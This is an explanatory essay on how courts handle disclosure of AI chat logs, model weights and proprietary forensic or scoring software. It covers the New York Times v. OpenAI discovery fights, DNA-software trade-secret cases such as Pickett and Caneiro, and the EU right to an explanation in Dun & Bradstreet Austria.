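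Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has voluntarily shared the question with OpenAI, but has not agreed to share it with a newspaper's lawyers. Removing names does not fully solve this, because the details people give can still identify them. The protective order is a better justification for disclosure than voluntary sharing, since it still binds the lawyers if they recognise someone.

In September 2025, however, Wang denied a request for logs. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted those of ChatExplorer, the Times's internal AI tool, for their fair use defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that she thought the companies had misunderstood which "use" matters in that defence. *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (Mealey's, 2025) puts the burden of reviewing and producing the logs at three months and nearly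 $1 million.

OpenAI can fairly point out that its own production cost far more, but the two sets of logs differed in relevance. Wang thought the Times's logs would prove nothing that mattered, whereas ChatGPT's logs are closely related to the central issues in the case.

### Redactions, deletions and the sanctions motion

OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

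On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, with the parties to agree on how to protect users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) notes that these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Later logs would understate the original problem. The dosing-app patient would face the same difficulty if the maker fixed the decimal-point error and then disclosed only logs from after the fix.

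The order also covered portions of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ibec's proposal to limit disclosure in Europe to records that the law already requires would have kept such a journal out of court. Wang also found that OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco had not prepared properly to testify. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her conclusion that his answers and the lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

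Monaco testified again in April, and the publishers based their 9 July 2026 motion for sanctions on his answers. They allege that OpenAI could search its training data and logs all along. They say that an internal project called Giraffe had built tools to find their articles, and that by June 2023, before the Times sued, OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations and tools to remove identifying details. Yet in May 2025 Monaco had sworn that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one.

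If the publishers are right, OpenAI's objections about cost and privacy are much weaker, because it had already done a good part of the work for its own purposes. But OpenAI had told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched the publishers' request. The public version of Monaco's testimony is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

OpenAI spent months opposing production of the 78 million conversations, then told the publishers in May 2026 that the conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The Product Liability Directive's rule on accessible evidence is meant to address this problem, since claimants can't use evidence they can't find.

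The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs into an unsearchable form and deleted billions more, some after Wang's preservation order. OpenAI had to replace about a million of the conversations chosen for the sample because of deletions, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion rounds the total up to 10% of the sample, but its figures come to about 9%. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved their articles from the web.

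They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs show (or would have shown) "substantial and systematic" copying, to tell the jury about that finding, and to award them costs. The finding would help them in roughly the same way that the EU's presumptions help a claimant whose opponent refuses to disclose evidence. For the deleted logs, though, they would first have to prove intent.

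OpenAI denies all of this. O'Brien and Noveck, in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, quote a spokesperson who called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of uninvolved people. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company said in its formal reply that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on the production. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the publishers had built the motion on practices that are routine in hard-fought cases.

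OpenAI in turn says the Times deleted evidence of how extensively the newspaper used OpenAI's models. In October 2026 the publishers' side withdrew a study after OpenAI showed that plaintiffs' lawyers had helped pay for it without saying so.

No ruling on the sanctions motion had become public by early December 2026. A month earlier, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not yet decided whether either side could win without a trial. The publishers counted at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in the discovery disputes. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies.

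### Model weights

No court is publicly known to have ordered a company to hand over a closed model's weights or open them to inspection, so a claimant who asked for weights today would have no well-known order to cite. Companies may have agreed to inspections privately, and courts seal many filings, so weights could have been disclosed or inspected without the public knowing.

Research on models with public weights gives an idea of what she might learn. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested how much of various books such models had memorised. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole continuation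 is the product of 50 such numbers:

$$P(\text{continuation}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

The product of the token probabilities can reach one half only if the model gives the correct token a probability of nearly 99% on average. A model is very unlikely to do that for a long run of ordinary prose unless it has memorised the passage. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the one-half threshold for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, so a result for one book or model is weak evidence about another.

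An expert who can only query a model may miss passages that this calculation would reveal. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of reproducing a passage, she would need about a thousand attempts on average to see it once. With the weights, she can calculate that chance without generating any text.

The calculation still doesn't show what users receive, because few of them type 50 tokens of a novel into a chatbot. OpenAI has made a similar objection to the examples in the Times's complaint, saying the newspaper manipulated its prompts to force ChatGPT to repeat articles. The publishers need the logs to find out how often ChatGPT repeats articles in normal use.

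The argument against handing over weights is that a leak could be irreversible, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass on copies. Law firms and outside experts are also unlikely to protect the weights as well as a leading AI company would. But the book test needs only the model's probabilities, which an expert could obtain on the company's own machines. A judge who can order that kind of access has little reason to order a copy of the weights. Testing the hiring software for age bias requires even less access, since the expert needs only the software's scores.

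### When the claimant is a victim

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the public release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. Because the issue was public access, not whether OpenAI had to produce the conversations to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and she found that it had not. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she withheld only narrow portions, including practical advice on making weapons and explosives.

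OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation as reasons for secrecy, but the police had not asked for it and the province opposed it. The plaintiffs had wanted some sexual content redacted. Corley refused because a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If another court decided that it does, companies might be able to use the Act to resist producing chats.

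Privacy is a much weaker objection in a case about one person's chats than in one about 20 million. If the dosing-app patient asks for her own session, the private information is hers and the search takes little work. She faces the Times's difficulties only if she asks for other users' logs.

The order for 20 million conversations would give the patient some help, but it does not bind other judges. Wang also thought the unrelated chats were relevant partly because of fair use, a defence the app maker would not need. The patient's claim might be worth a few hundred thousand dollars, while the copyright cases could be worth billions, so a proportionate request would be far smaller. A sample of several thousand sessions might still be enough to estimate the error rate.

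Cost would probably be a bigger obstacle for a plaintiff than the legal test. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the award and pay for experts in advance, so they need cases that can cover those expenses. Few could afford to spend two years arguing over whether a company can search its own logs. Most victims will not have a provincial government suing alongside them, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do.

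*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that individuals can win such a dispute. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car sent its crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla later said it could not find the data.

According to an August 2025 *Washington Post* investigation, the plaintiffs hired a hacker who recovered the data from the car's computer and found evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyer told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything. That month, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, mostly in punitive damages.

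The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer because they had access to the car's computer. The dosing-app patient has only her phone and a screenshot. If the maker says it cannot find the log of her session, she has no second copy to check.

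## Trade secrets against the right to see the evidence

Even a company that finds the missing log may refuse to disclose how the system that produced it works, claiming that this is a trade secret. In American civil cases, courts usually resolve this objection with a protective order. Criminal courts have often let it block disclosure altogether, even though the defendant could go to prison.

### How the privilege works

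A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence. The party claiming trade-secret privilege is often a third party, the company whose software the prosecution used. New Jersey's statute, quoted by the Appellate Division in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), lets the owner refuse to disclose a trade secret unless that would tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (Samuelson, 2017) points out that judges created the privilege in most states, so judges could also correct it.

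The company must show that it has a trade secret. The accused must then show that he needs the secret information, which is hard when he has never seen the program. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), California prosecutors had linked Martell Chubbs to a 1977 murder with TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA that is too scarce or too mixed for ordinary methods. He asked for its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. An appeals court overturned an order in his favour because he had not shown that he needed the code to test the program's reliability.

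Programs of this kind report a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA result} \mid \text{the accused contributed})}{P(\text{DNA result} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}$$

A ratio of 10,000 means that the result is 10,000 times more probable if the accused's DNA is in the sample than if it is not. It does not mean that he is 10,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. To calculate the two probabilities, the program needs assumptions about, for example, how often a test misses DNA that is present. Programs with different assumptions can give different ratios for the same sample. An expert can check a breathalyser against a blood test, but no laboratory can measure the true ratio to check a program against.

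Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have also refused access to forensic source code, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. The New Jersey Appellate Division traced many of the refusals involving TrueAllele to a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling. The Pennsylvania court accepted a claim by TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, that validation studies, which run a program on test samples, were the best test of its reliability. Only two such studies of TrueAllele existed at the time, and Perlin had co-written both. Later courts, including the one in *Chubbs*, relied on the Pennsylvania ruling without looking further.

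A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report with a risk score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The program's maker would not disclose how it weighed the information it used. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed the score because Loomis could check that information and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy. But checking the information doesn't help someone whose complaint is that the program weighs it wrongly. The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views and then declined to hear the case, as the law blog Written Description (2017) recounts.

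Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that the trade secret privilege should not apply in criminal trials at all. Trade secret law protects a company against rivals who steal its secrets, but the privilege withholds those secrets even from a defendant who has no wish to compete. Wexler also considers the privilege ahistorical, and unnecessary because companies have other protection.

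Perlin responds that at least ten other groups have developed similar software and that a leaked secret would be valuable to them. That is a good reason to keep competitors' employees away from the code, but not to keep out an expert with no stake in a rival product.

### What experts found in the code

*United States v. Johnson*, a federal case in New York, showed what an outside expert could find. New York City's medical examiner's office had developed its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and courts had heard its results in thousands of prosecutions. The office asked the judge to block a subpoena for the program's code, and the judge refused.

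The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that FST did not follow the method its developers had described in testimony and publications. The program compares DNA at multiple locations on the genome. It could drop a location from the calculation, without alerting the user, when the combined frequency of the genetic variants there exceeded 0.97.

Dropping a location can raise or lower the likelihood ratio, depending on whether the DNA there counted for or against a match. The New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt. The digital rights group EFF says, more cautiously, that the function could tip the scales against a defendant. After the disclosure, the medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out FST. The news organisation ProPublica later persuaded the court to make the code public.

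FST was central to the *Pickett* decision. Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Ordinary DNA analysis connected him to a ski mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method. TrueAllele connected him to a revolver.

Cybergenetics, which owned the program, had offered to let a defence expert read the code under video surveillance and take notes by hand. The expert could not run the code and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the company's terms. Perlin estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour, so reading all 170,000 would take about eight and a half years of full-time work.

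The appeals court rejected those terms. It ordered disclosure of the code, testing records, bug reports and change log under a protective order that the trial judge would write. Cybergenetics would still have serious protection, since the defence had proposed to exclude anyone with an interest in competing software and accepted civil and criminal penalties for wilful breaches. The judges noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California contains no automatic fine, even though those cases can involve some of the world's most valuable software.

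A New Jersey defendant must still show a particular need for the material. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secret; and anything unusual about the case. The ruling covers new DNA software that a prosecution expert relies on, so it would not protect the dosing-app patient, though she could use its reasoning. Her case is weaker in one respect, because she would not go to prison if she lost.

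### Whether testing can replace the code

Developers say that reading code is a poor way to find out whether a program works. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* argues for testing it on samples instead. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program includes someone whose DNA is absent. This gives an error rate, which nobody can get by reading 170,000 lines of code.

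*State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a New Jersey Superior Court murder case involving TrueAllele's main competitor, STRmix, strengthened the evidence for this view. Defence experts inspected STRmix's code under protective orders, but none completed a comprehensive review. Adams, the expert who had examined FST, spent three days trying to build a working copy and failed. The judge criticised him for not asking the developers for help, although Adams said he had contacted their lawyers. Another expert, Paul Martin, examined two versions and thought the code was professional, but the defence had not hired him to look for bugs.

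After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge admitted the DNA evidence. He relied partly on a study that pooled data from 31 laboratories and compared DNA mixtures with about 20 million people who had not contributed to them. He also cited an international forensic genetics commission that doubts examining code in court is useful. The commission also says that developers should provide the code if a court wants it, provided their commercial interests are protected.

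*Caneiro* also weakens part of the reasoning in *Pickett*. The *Pickett* court said that independent reviewers of STRmix's code had found errors affecting sixty cases, but it acknowledged elsewhere in the opinion that testing had found the errors first. STRmix (2021) disputed several statements in the briefs supporting Pickett. The *Caneiro* judge found that an expert behind one of those briefs had relied on newspaper reports and described them inaccurately.

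Developers have a harder time explaining away FST, because it had passed validation studies and still contained the undisclosed function. Its programmers may have added that function after a study was finished. The civil rights group Upturn raised the same problem in *Pickett*, where the version of TrueAllele used was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Testing can establish a program's error rate on certain samples, but that rate may no longer apply once the program changes. The log of changes might therefore be more useful to a defendant than most of the code.

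It also matters who does the testing. Perlin wrote six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele and advised on the seventh. Of the 112 STRmix articles counted in *Caneiro*, 95 had at least one STRmix developer as an author. The judge was satisfied because anonymous reviewers had approved the papers, but reviewers normally read a paper without rerunning the program.

Testing matters more than source code for systems that learn from data. Source code can reveal a hidden rule, but a face recognition model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, so a defendant needs to know how often the model picks the wrong person when given photographs like the one in his case.

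In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey's appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide information about face recognition software, including its error rates. New York police had used the software to find a possible match for a robber filmed in New Jersey, and witnesses then picked Arteaga's photograph. Arteaga needed this information even if no jury ever heard about the match, because an unreliable search could have put an innocent man's photograph in front of the witnesses.

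### Attempts to change the rules

Removing trade-secret privilege would not always force disclosure of how such systems work. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a separate doctrine that allows police and prosecutors to use the results of secret investigative methods without telling the defence how those methods work. A police department could rely on this doctrine even if the software company did not object to disclosure.

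The problem also arises outside criminal trials. Public bodies use automated systems in parole decisions and family courts, where the people affected may have weaker rights to evidence than someone on trial for murder. In *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, Katyal (2019) argues that protecting civil rights requires limits on secrecy throughout intellectual property law and government.

One objection to compelled disclosure is that companies would invest less in software they could not keep secret. According to Written Description, the legal scholar Natalie Ram argues that criminal justice technology does not need trade secrecy to reach an efficient level of innovation. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) favours limits adapted to the context over a general solution. Supervised inspection fits that approach because it preserves most of a company's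 advantage over its competitors.

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would have stopped companies from using trade secrets to withhold evidence from criminal defendants. It would also have had a federal agency develop testing standards, so its sponsors wanted both testing and access. Wexler (2025) notes on her CV that the bill twice included a proposal from her article. Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans reintroduced it in February 2024, and Takano's office said that trade secrets should "never trump" defendants' rights (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2024). Congress had not passed the bill when its term ended in January 2025.

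Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has also stalled. The text reproduced by Bexis (2025) would let a court admit machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if the evidence met the reliability standards that apply to experts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant and that the advisory committee planned a small conference for the fall.

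Even if adopted, the rule would govern what a jury may hear and would not give anyone a right to inspect software. It would not have applied in *Pickett*, because Perlin testified as an expert. It might still encourage disclosure in cases without an expert, since a party using secret software would have to prove it was reliable.

A related idea is to repeal the existing rule on authenticating machine output. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay examining federal opinions up to April 2026, describes a warning that repeal could complicate the use of simple machine records.

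### A refused phone contract in Vienna

European law gives some people a right to an explanation even if they don't sue for damages. The leading case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy through an automated assessment.

CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, but neither explained why she had failed the check.

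An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the decision. The court that heard her challenge appointed an expert, who thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores for comparison. The judges then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a "genuine right to an explanation". Even if its system is complex, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how.

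The explanation has to help the person contest the decision. A formula alone does not satisfy this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. She might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then correct a wrong moving date or argue that frequent moves are weak evidence of her ability to pay €10.

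If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. They left the Vienna court to apply these principles to CK's case, more than five years after she had won the Austrian ruling.

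The decision gave CK a stronger right to an explanation about a phone contract than Loomis had when he was sentenced to prison. That right does not entitle her to source code or weights. A judge could let her see part of a formula after weighing the competing interests, but the company does not have to disclose its full algorithm to everyone it rejects.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The same court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the business receiving it relies on it heavily. The 56-year-old job applicant could use that ruling if the recruiter routinely followed the software's ranking, but would struggle if the recruiter had really considered all forty candidates. The dosing-app patient has an even weaker claim, because the app gave her advice and she decided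 whether to follow it.

### What each remedy reveals and risks

A judge who accepts that a system contains a trade secret still has several ways to let someone test it.

| Remedy | What the affected person gets | Main weakness | Risk to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The reasons for her result and what would have changed it | She cannot check whether it is true | Low, unless it reveals a valuable method |
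| Review by the judge or authority alone | Whatever the reviewer decides to pass on | Nobody on her side can challenge what the reviewer sees | Very low |
| Inspection by her expert | The results of tests on the actual system | It depends on time, tools and the company's cooperation | Moderate: the expert may leak or reuse what she learns |
| Full production | A copy that her experts can test repeatedly | It costs a lot to examine and store safely | High: a leak may be impossible to reverse |

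An explanation is the easiest remedy to provide and will sometimes settle the matter. CK's case shows why it may not be enough, since the company's account contradicted the result. In a discrimination case, even an accurate explanation can mislead. The job applicant might learn that the software never considered her age, but not that it marked her down for a graduation date that revealed her age.

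Review by a judge alone protects the secret well but relies on the judge to notice what is wrong. Few judges could have spotted the FST function in the code, and a judge who sees the material without the claimant's expert may hear only the company's interpretation. A data protection authority may have technical staff, and a court can appoint its own expert, as the Vienna court did. Review by a judge alone works best for narrower questions, such as whether a document contains a trade secret or which paragraphs to redact.

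If the dispute is about how the system behaves, inspection by the claimant's expert is usually better. It can fail, as *Caneiro* showed, so the order should require a working copy of the right version, enough time, and a named engineer to answer questions. An afternoon of supervised tests with altered graduation dates could help the job applicant more than months with the source code.

Full production makes sense for documents such as bug reports and change logs, which are easy to copy and which a company can redact. For source code, as for weights, supervised tests can usually replace a copy. But a company that refuses those tests, or makes them impossible, has a much weaker objection to handing over a copy.
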